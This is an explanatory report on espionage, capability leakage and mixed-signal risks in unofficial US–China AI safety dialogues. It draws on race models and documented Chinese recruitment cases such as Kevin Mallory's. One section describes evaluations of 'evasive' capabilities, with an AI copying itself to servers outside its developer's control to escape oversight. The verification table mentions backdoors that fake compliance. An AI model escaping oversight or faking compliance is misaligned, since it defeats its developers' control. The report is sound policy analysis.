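# Risks of unofficial AI safety channels: espionage, influence operations and mixed signals

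## What are unofficial AI safety channels, and what do critics fear?

Unofficial AI safety channels are private meetings at which scientists, former officials and think-tank researchers from rival states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Meetings between Chinese participants and Americans or Europeans get most of the attention, because the United States and China build the most capable systems. Topics include AI-directed cyberattacks and biological weapons, the use of AI in nuclear command, and systems that escape human control. None of the participants can sign agreements on behalf of a government. American and Soviet scientists met in a similar way at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. Critics question, as they did then, who else is attending and whose views the speakers are really passing on.

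### The three tracks

Diplomats number talks between states by how official they are. Track 1 means official talks between governments. The first Track 1 talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 means unofficial talks between private people from rival states, who speak only for themselves. One such meeting was under way in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes it from the American side. Track 1.5 means informal talks between private experts and some officials, who take part in a personal capacity. A Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August 2026 covered guardrails for AI, according to a social media post by one participant, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. Reuters cited the post in The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September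 AI safety talks*. A "dialogue" is one organized series of Track 1.5 or Track 2 meetings.

The Thai meeting gives some idea of what people do at a Track 2 event. The series had taken up AI around 2018, and by 2020 its members were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about what a lethal autonomous weapon is until both put their definitions on paper. The group also played out scenarios, including one in which an algorithm's error causes a weapon from one imaginary country to kill a pilot from another. The players concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident. That led them to move from general principles towards testing standards and how a country should investigate such an accident.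 In Thailand the Americans hoped to finalize the standards.

People in unofficial talks can still be in contact with their governments. Shanahan's team met Pentagon officials before its trip and planned to meet them again afterwards, and another former official in the group spoke of debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". Officials also sometimes bring their own ideas to unofficial talks. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council when China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022. She told NPR in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that she and her colleagues floated ideas for resuming the talks in Track 2 meetings, then took those ideas back into formal negotiation.

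A back channel is a private line that a government knowingly uses to pass messages outside its normal diplomacy. The same person can work in a back channel and an unofficial dialogue at once. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial (Track 2) US–China dialogue on AI. In the late summer of 2026 he was also sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks, according to an anonymous source quoted in a Reuters report in The Korea Times. A Chinese listener could reasonably wonder which role he was speaking in.

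### Who convenes the dialogues, and who comes

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Its best-known figures in the early years were John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Most participants are strategists, and they mostly discuss military issues.

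The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, draw more on computer scientists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, from China. They sign public statements at the end. Other organizers deliberately avoid this. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. She attended several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer of 2026.

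Other American hosts have added AI to older programmes. The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that has worked on exchanges since 1972, runs several Track 2 series. Beran was about to lead it in September 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington runs an economic dialogue that now includes AI. The number of such dialogues depends on how one defines them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, counts twelve Track 2 dialogues on the subject between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who is now a researcher at the institute GovAI, cites that figure in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

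Chinese participants usually have closer ties to their government than American ones do. The Americans tend to be retired officials, like Shanahan, or to work for private think tanks and universities. The Chinese come mostly from institutions that the state owns or supervises. Tsinghua is a public university. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Academy, called at Davos in January 2026 for official AI talks to resume. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published an essay on AI and strategic stability on the eve of the May 2026 summit. Western researchers have long linked CICIR to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and security service. The newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* gathers the views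 of such people and cautions that these views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate inside China.

A passing remark in DefenseScoop also suggests this. The anonymous American recalled a heated exchange over acceptable error rates that began when a participant proposed, perhaps as a joke, a safety level of 75%. The American called this man "a Chinese official". If that description was exact, a serving official was meeting with retired ones.

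The pattern also appears outside AI. Chinese and American political parties held their 2026 dialogue in Beijing on 12 November. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported that the American participants came from US parties, strategy circles and business, and that the Chinese participants included government departments, local authorities, research institutes, universities and civic bodies. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, received the Americans the next day and urged more cooperation on AI.

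This is a difference of degree, as the Pentagon briefings show. Chinese participants' statements are more likely to match a position Beijing has cleared and to reach somebody with power, which is a good reason to talk to them. But they also have less room to depart from that position, and may have to report to people their hosts would never have invited. American participants can say what they like, but Beijing cannot be sure whether anybody in the White House will hear of it. That uncertainty may have grown, since some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than its predecessors did.

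### The official talks

After Geneva in May 2024, the US and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. During Donald Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months for them to happen. In early September a Treasury spokesperson still denied that any meeting was planned, while Reuters' sources described its agenda. By 21 September the two teams had discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit later that week, the governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)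 quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence") and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026".

Whether that exchange took place is unconfirmed. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reports that both governments had settled on 27 November and that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September round. On 24 November, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's column on what the two sides should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still described the exchange as set for that month.

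Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about them.

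### Four fears, in two capitals

Critics of unofficial contact fear technical leakage, because an engineer who explains how to make a system safe may also explain how to make it more powerful, or accidentally reveal how capable an unreleased system is. They also fear recruitment, since a conference gives an intelligence officer a polite reason to meet people with access and write to them afterwards. Another concern is influence operations, in which a state tries to change what foreigners believe or do while hiding its role or purpose. Critics also worry about mixed signals, which are contradictory messages about a country's position from speakers whose authority the listener cannot judge. Some also say that participants may be breaking the Logan Act, a 1799 American law against unauthorized negotiation with foreign governments.

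The FBI has warned academics and former officials for years about recruitment through conferences, paid consulting and professional networks. Political opposition to talks comes from people who, as Kimmel puts it, see China itself as the top AI safety risk. By his account, they argue that Beijing has an incentive to concede very little in direct talks, and that drawn-out negotiations preserve a status quo that suits it in some fields. The two sides also attach different meanings to the same words. "Secure and controllable" AI, for example, can mean AI that protects its users or AI that is safe from foreign interference. The critics also cite weak enforcement of earlier Chinese promises on cyber theft and trade, as well as distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In June 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot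 AI of distilling Anthropic's model Fable.

Kimmel grants most of these points but still thinks cooperation is worthwhile on risks that threaten both countries. Most of the points are objections to bargaining with Beijing at all, and none is about wrongdoing at a particular Track 2 meeting. Distilling a model requires access to its outputs, which a seminar does not provide.

Any contact still raises suspicion of spying. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and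 competition* (2026). The story did not involve a dialogue, but it is unlikely to have made organizers' work easier.

People who attend the meetings do not deny that somebody may be taking notes for a spy service. The anonymous former official in DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included "somebody whose job it is to collect information on us". The official did not mind, because the Americans want to get information across and an intelligence report would get it there faster. That is a reasonable answer for information the Americans intend to share, but it does not address what they reveal by accident.

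Beijing has its own version of each fear, influenced by a sense that China is the underdog in AI, which Shanahan reports from his own meetings. Being behind makes disclosure riskier, and Kimmel observes that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control usually requires. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal what they knew. On recruitment, the MSS has used a public social media account since 2023 to warn Chinese citizens, including scholars, about foreign intelligence services.

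Chinese suspicion of influence work extends to the idea of AI safety itself. Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and Kimmel thinks Beijing may read ambitious proposals for a deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. KPBS reported that when American AI companies pushed in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow frontier development, the idea went over badly in China. Scholars who favour talks share some of this wariness. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange safety-incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept a passive role in review frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

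Chinese listeners already had reason to be confused by mixed signals from the United States in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted American officials, who were discussing guardrails with China, with Trump, who rejected them in public. Unofficial talks can add to the confusion by making Chinese officials too hopeful. Kimmel asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and people active in Track 2 work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the Track 2 group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The veterans gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair open-source software. A Chinese official who learned about American intentions mainly from the Track 2 group would probably expect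 more from Washington than its negotiators think they can deliver.

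## What could a technical conversation give away?

The former official who did not mind a spy taking notes was thinking of messages the Americans wanted to send, but scientists and engineers in the same room can also reveal things that their governments or employers would rather keep secret. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of leak. Capabilities diffusion, which the paper calls proliferation, is the spread of knowledge about how to build more powerful AI systems. Unintended capabilities disclosure is revealing how capable a government's or developer's AI systems are, against its wishes. An engineer who explains how to train a model to find software flaws contributes to diffusion. If she lets slip that her company already has such a model, she discloses a capability, even if her listener doesn't know how to build one.

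### How information gets out

A conversation usually has to include some technical detail to spread know-how. Suppose an American describes how her lab trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a Chinese colleague asks why the earlier attempts failed. A full answer would cover the training data, the order of the steps and the approaches that wasted six months. Someone building a rival system could use all of that, whatever the colleague's reason for asking.

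Guest and Williams see two likely ways for participants to disclose sensitive information without sharing any technical content. A participant may deliberately reveal a capability that their government wanted kept quiet, believing that candour builds trust. Or the subject may make disclosure hard to avoid, since people who compare the research areas their countries are investing in will probably reveal something about what the money has produced. Guest and Williams do not count it as a leak when a government chooses to release such information, for instance under an arms control agreement.

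A rival that learns of a strong AI-based cyber defence can invest in better attacks or plan a strategy that does not rely on cyberattacks. If it learns that the AI running some critical infrastructure is unreliable, it knows what to attack. Disclosure may also embolden a government that had held back because it was unsure what its opponent could do. Diffusion of technical knowledge is harmful because it improves the rival's systems and adds to the number of developers who could cause a serious accident.

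The country in the lead has more to lose from its knowledge spreading because it has more to teach, but the country behind also has reasons to fear disclosure. A Chinese engineer who describes an ingenious way to train a model with very little memory might also reveal how short of chips his company is, which American export control officials would like to know. Some leaks also stay useful longer than others. News about an unreleased model loses most of its value when the company releases it, while a training method can stay useful until someone publishes it or finds a better one.

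### Safety work that also makes systems more useful

A rule that participants in a dialogue may discuss safety but not capabilities can be hard to follow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example. After its first round of training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly.

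RLHF teaches a language model to refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas if the raters prefer a refusal, and the same procedure makes it a better assistant if they prefer clear answers to rambling ones. An assistant that reliably follows instructions is safer for its users and also more useful to an army. A safety technique's capability externality is how much it also makes an AI system more useful or powerful, and RLHF has a large one. Guest and Williams give another example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where research that began for safety reasons seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

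Researchers published the basic RLHF method in 2017, so nobody gives anything away by explaining it now. The risk lies in unpublished refinements, such as better ways of collecting or supplementing human raters' judgements. Chinese researchers also develop refinements, such as Safe RLHF, which a team at Peking University published in 2023. An American who heard about work like that before publication would gain from the conversation.

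### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at joint research as well as talk. They consider four risks:

- Joint work could advance the global frontier, so that everybody ends up with more powerful and possibly more dangerous systems.
- It could help the rival in particular, which matters most to a country that thinks it is ahead.
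- It could expose sensitive information outside AI. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, perhaps by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then rate these risks in four areas of work. Verification covers methods for checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a company used in a training run. Protocols are agreed procedures, including company safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to computing clusters. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safely it behaves. The table gives the ratings and summarizes the reasons for them.

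| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: the work checks claims about a system and does not improve it. Partners can avoid the few methods that uncover new properties. | Minimal: partners can restrict checks to properties that all of them already know. | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of sensitive hardware, though some designs avoid this. | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance. Open code and rewards for finding bugs reduce the risk. |
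| Protocols | Minimal: drafters write down existing knowledge. | Minimal: drafters can keep to what all parties already know. | Minimal: the work draws mostly on widely known material, and drafters can leave out security matters. | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though some participants have used standards to serve their own interests. |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools could help capability research but are not critical to it. | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own systems, though its partners might notice. | Moderate: partners who build on existing national systems may have to describe them. | Moderate: a partner could divert shared computing power or plant a backdoor. |
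| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests measure systems. Techniques for drawing out peak performance add little to the frontier compared with dedicated capability work. | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn those techniques and apply them to its own systems. | Moderate: tests for cyber or weapons skills need specialist knowledge that is itself sensitive. | Minimal to moderate: sharing test methods does little harm. Joint testing may give a partner access to a model, though misuse would probably not go completely unnoticed. |

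No rating goes above moderate, partly because many of them assume careful partners who "can avoid" a risky method or "can restrict" a check to what everyone knows. The table therefore describes cooperation that goes according to plan. The ratings are also judgements unsupported by measurements, and some of the people who made them have a stake in the answer. Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk were at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A sceptic in Congress would probably choose harsher labels. The reasons for the ratings are more useful than the labels, because an organizer can check them against a particular agenda.

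Much of the table also concerns closer cooperation than a dialogue involves. People cannot plant a backdoor through conversation alone, and seminar participants do not get access to each other's computing clusters. A meeting is more likely to help the rival or expose other sensitive information.

When discussing evaluations, a tester can give away a real improvement in one sentence by mentioning an unpublished technique for getting better performance from a model. Testers need such techniques to find out the most a model can do, and they are often simple. For example, adding the instruction to "think step by step" markedly improved language models' performance on many tasks, and developers later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

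Verification is easier to discuss, because the listener can learn less. Finding out which data a developer used to train a model is an open-ended investigation, while checking its claim that it used a particular dataset produces a yes or a no. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The comparison works less well for on-site inspections, because an inspector who comes to count chips in a data centre will also see its security systems. Still, Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety identified verification research as a possible area for cooperation.

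### Which topics are safer

Guest and Williams sort topics mainly by whether people can discuss them without non-public information. Regulation is fairly easy to discuss without it. For example, participants can learn from comparing China's preference for a single national AI regulator with the American and British practice of using several. New international institutions, "red lines" that no developer should cross, and ways to keep dangerous AI from third parties are also fairly easy to discuss. If participants rely on published research, they can also discuss how an AI accident might happen.

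Technical safety methods differ in how much they also advance AI capabilities, and Guest and Williams prefer three areas where they expect this side effect to be small. Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when AI systems belonging to different owners interact, as trading algorithms did in the financial "flash crash" of 2010. Work on power aversion tries to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that its task does not call for, which if anything makes the system less capable. Anomaly detection flags odd behavior by a system, or inputs unlike anything in its training data. A participant who explains how one of these methods works on a particular unreleased model may still reveal something about the model.

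Guest and Williams distinguish between evaluations of offensive and evasive capabilities. Offensive capabilities include knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. Evasive capabilities would help a system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. Evaluators often test for a capability by trying to bring it out, so instructions for an offensive test partly explain how to get offensive help from a model. Guest and Williams consider evasive tests safer to share because a rival would struggle to turn an AI that escapes all human control into a weapon against another country.

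That argument has a weak point. A system that can copy itself and keep working unsupervised has skills that companies want in ordinary AI agents. Guest and Williams partly concede this, noting that tests of autonomous replication by the evaluation group METR might help anyone trying to design better agents. As commercial value depends more on agents working alone, it becomes harder to treat tests of evasion as harmless.

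Their higher-risk topics include techniques for improving human feedback and the details of how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), because a thief could use those details. A less obvious topic is the policy question of which AI risks regulators should tackle first, since an honest answer may depend on what somebody has seen in a system that is not yet public.

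This caution makes the conversations less useful. Participants who discuss only published papers leak almost nothing, but they also learn little they couldn't have read on their own. Guest and Williams accept that several of these discussions would be more productive if people could draw on unreleased systems, but they do not try to settle how much of that benefit is worth giving up.

### When a safety practice reveals a capability

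A participant can keep every technical detail secret and still give away a capability by describing a precaution. Guest and Williams use the example of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. If a participant mentions that a lab has begun red-teaming for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the lab's systems could plausibly pose it. A sudden tightening of security may have the same effect. A delegation may also give away a capability if it keeps returning to AI-enabled cyberattacks when the agenda covers every kind of catastrophe.

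Published safety frameworks can make these inferences more precise. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied measures such as internal compartments for sensitive information to a higher level of model capability. Outsiders cannot easily see such measures, but if an employee complained about new compartments, a listener who knew the policy could infer that the company had probably reached that level or expected to soon.

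Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a remark like this should change a listener's beliefs.

**Illustration (all numbers invented).** A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a certain dangerous capability. A lab that has it would red-team for it with a probability of 90%. A lab that does not have it might do so anyway, as a precaution, with a probability of 30%. The listener then hears that the lab is red-teaming for it:

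P(capability | red-teaming) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

Out of 100 such labs, 20 would have the capability, and 18 of those would be red-teaming for it. Another 24 would be red-teaming for it without having it. So 18 of the 42 labs that red-team for the capability would have it.

The estimate more than doubles, even though nobody has mentioned what any model can do. A second, independent hint of the same strength would raise it to about 69%. But a listener who concluded from the first remark alone that the lab had the capability would be wrong more often than right.

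How much the remark reveals depends on the gap between the share of labs with the capability that red-team for it (90%) and the share of labs without it that do (30%). If the second share rose to 80%, the remark would raise the estimated chance that the lab has the capability only from 20% to about 22%. A norm that every lab should test for every major danger would therefore make the tests safer to talk about. Labs that already publish a list of the dangers they test for would reveal little more by mentioning those tests.

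### Does disclosure make a race more dangerous?

A leak that hurts one country might also make everyone less safe. Two rivals who learn that they are nearly tied may both cut corners on safety. But a rival who learns that the other side is less advanced than it feared may slow down. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem and reached different conclusions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI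 works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The risk then depends on what the teams know. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
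- 42% if both teams know both

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is usually more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if the other team is weak too, which happens less often than a close race. The exception is when enmity is low and taking risks counts for more than skill. With enmity (*e*) and the relative importance of skill (μ) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

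Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the better team always wins. Their two states draw capabilities and choose safety in much the same way, but luck also plays a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

P(state 1 wins) = exp(*m k*₁) / [exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)]

The parameter *m*, "decisiveness", measures how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and more than 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

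In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. A state that knows it is level with its rival has little reason to give up safety if the extra speed barely improves its chances, and one that knows it is far behind may stop trying to win. With private knowledge, a weak state has to guess how strong its rival is, and may take risks to catch a rival that isn't ahead.

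Whether disclosure is dangerous in these models therefore depends largely on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks the first company to automate AI research will win even with a tiny head start has more reason to worry about disclosure than someone who expects luck and new ideas to keep changing who leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures. Physicists in rival countries were still publishing on nuclear fission in open journals at the start of the Second World War, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea, and far more money went into speed.

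The paper's best example of danger from ignorance is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is the opposite case, in which a public Soviet success with a close American rival set off a sprint. These cases illustrate the paper's model but don't test it, because there is only one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, and the fit is sometimes loose. For example, the paper lists South Africa's secret nuclear programme under a small gap with a capable leader, although the superpowers were vastly ahead of it.

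More recent work examines whether rivals can sustain a mutual slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If each firm can see the other's progress, the threat of a renewed race can hold both back. But if a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a product, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh had companies in mind but think the results might apply to the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would stop if they knew their rivals were stopping. When these firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

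*The IAEA Solution* makes a case for diffusion in which the leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, who gives up a more dangerous line of development in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal can work only for some sizes of the gap between the two. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simulated race became less careful when they fell behind, which is evidence against the idea that a laggard who knows its position will relax. Governments may not behave like people playing a game, but if they do, telling a rival how far behind it is could be a bad idea.

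These models mostly compare rivals who have reliable knowledge of each other's progress with rivals who don't, whereas a remark at a dialogue shifts one side's estimate a little, perhaps in the wrong direction. Guest and Williams worry about participants who hint at impressive secret projects that nobody in the room can verify. A government that believed a false hint would be racing against a project that doesn't exist. A frank conversation could also correct an exaggerated fear, which is one of the usual arguments for holding dialogues. Guest and Williams conclude that national security is a stronger reason than race dynamics to worry about disclosure. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

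### What a rival could learn without a meeting

Guest and Williams, like Bucknall and colleagues, describe leaks that could happen in an AI dialogue but cite no known case. How much a leak would matter depends on what a Chinese or American lab can already find out by other means, and in 2026 labs have many.

Published research is the most open route. American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Since overtaking Britain in 2017, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although Americans still write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. People who write a paper together may share code, data and failed experiments for months, whereas participants in a dialogue meet for a few days, usually with policy people in the room.

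Publishing a model's weights gives away even more. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, measure what it can do and train it further, so the developer is deliberately spreading a capability as well as disclosing it. Chinese companies do this too. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. An American engineer could learn more from those files than from a weekend of conversation with a cautious DeepSeek employee.

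When researchers are hired by a new employer, they bring years of practical judgement that they have never written down, and the employer can ask them questions every day. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and influenced AI development worldwide.

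The White House has accused Moonshot AI of distillation, which requires a large number of answers from a stronger model. A company can try to collect these answers through ordinary customer accounts, without meeting anybody.

Cyber theft could yield the most. Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model gets the finished product without paying for the training, and can test it to find out exactly what it does. A dialogue could help a thief if a participant described how a company guards its weights, but Guest and Williams already advise keeping that subject off the agenda.

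A conversation carries very little information compared with these routes, but it can include things that are hard to learn elsewhere. Papers mostly report what worked, so a competitor would like to hear about the expensive experiments that failed. Hundreds of published ideas look promising, and an insider knows which ones her colleagues take seriously. An employee may also know what the next model can do, months before the public does. A listener can ask follow-up questions, and may get to know someone worth contacting again.

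The danger depends heavily on who attends. A retired general may know a good deal about military planning, but he cannot explain how to train a frontier model. A professor who publishes everything has few secrets to give away. But the head of safety at a leading AI company could save a competitor months of work by honestly answering one question over dinner about what her team tried and dropped.

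## How do intelligence services exploit expert exchanges?

An intelligence service that wanted to know what that head of safety had tried and dropped could get to know her, pay her for something harmless and ask for a little more each time, rather than rely on luck at one dinner. American courts and Western security agencies have published a fair amount about how Chinese services do this. Most of it concerns soldiers, officials and former spies, so it is less clear how much applies to scientists at an AI dialogue.

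### From a trial report to secret work

Intelligence officers share this work with others. In *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017), a sworn statement to a Virginia court supporting one arrest, FBI counterintelligence agent Stephen Green described the roles involved. Spotters notice people with useful access, and assessors judge whether those people might cooperate. Trusted go-betweens, who may pose as academics, journalists or business people, can then approach a target while the officer stays hidden. Green adds that Chinese services prefer to meet their sources inside China, and will arrange or pay for the trip.

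On 3 June 2026 the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, issued a joint bulletin on the online version of this method. They attribute it to China's military intelligence services. The American edition, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, sets out five steps:

1. An officer posing as a recruiter for a consultancy, think tank or personnel firm advertises for a foreign policy or defence analyst. The recruiter ranks the applicants by how likely they are to know something sensitive.
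2. If there is an interview, it takes place by video, and the recruiter may ask about the applicant's contacts in government.
3. The applicant writes a trial report, perhaps on trade or on China's relations with another country.
4. The recruiter explains that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app.
5. The applicant receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of somebody they have never met. More sensitive information earns more.

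The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* adds that a recruiter may invite the target abroad to meet the "clients", who are intelligence officers. Some recruiters never admit whom they work for, so that the target can keep claiming not to know.

The trial report matters because a cautious person can write it from public sources without feeling they have done anything wrong. By the time the client asks for something that isn't public, the writer has already taken money from a stranger and may not want their employer to find out.

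The five agencies say the targets include academics and think-tank employees as well as soldiers and officials. They argue that a service can combine unclassified remarks about policy with more sensitive reports to build a fuller picture. Beijing has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

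### Kevin Mallory

Kevin Mallory had worked in American intelligence for 20 years, including as a CIA case officer and at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. He spoke fluent Mandarin. He left government in 2012 and lost his top-secret clearance. By early 2017 he was running a consultancy from his home in Virginia and had missed at least two mortgage payments.

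According to the appeal court's opinion in *US v. Kevin Mallory* (Niemeyer, 2022), a man who presented himself as a Chinese business recruiter first contacted Mallory on LinkedIn in February 2017 about consulting work. The recruiter passed him on to "Michael Yang", who claimed to work for a Chinese think tank. Green identifies the think tank as the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory's notes from their first video call, on 21 February, show that Yang was interested in THAAD, an American missile defence system.

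Before flying to Shanghai in March, Mallory asked Yang to have a phone waiting for him in a sealed envelope inside a second envelope, so he could tell whether anyone had tampered with it. Soon after arriving, he emailed Yang nine unclassified pages as "examples", including a list of military intelligence acronyms and a document with the CIA's seal. A former DIA director of operations testified that a would-be source might do this to show a suspected intelligence officer what he had access to. Mallory later told investigators he realized during the March meetings that Yang and Yang's supervisor, "Mr. Ding", were intelligence officers looking for government secrets.

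By his own account, he also wrote them two short unclassified papers on American policy and received $10,000 in March and $15,000 in April. The officers encouraged him to look for another government job. On the second trip Yang gave him a smartphone adapted for secret messages and taught him to use it.

Customs officers in Chicago searched Mallory on his way home in April and found $16,500 in undeclared cash. He told them the phone was a present for his wife. A few days later he took nine documents containing classified information, 47 pages in all, to a FedEx shop near his home and paid a clerk to scan and then shred them.

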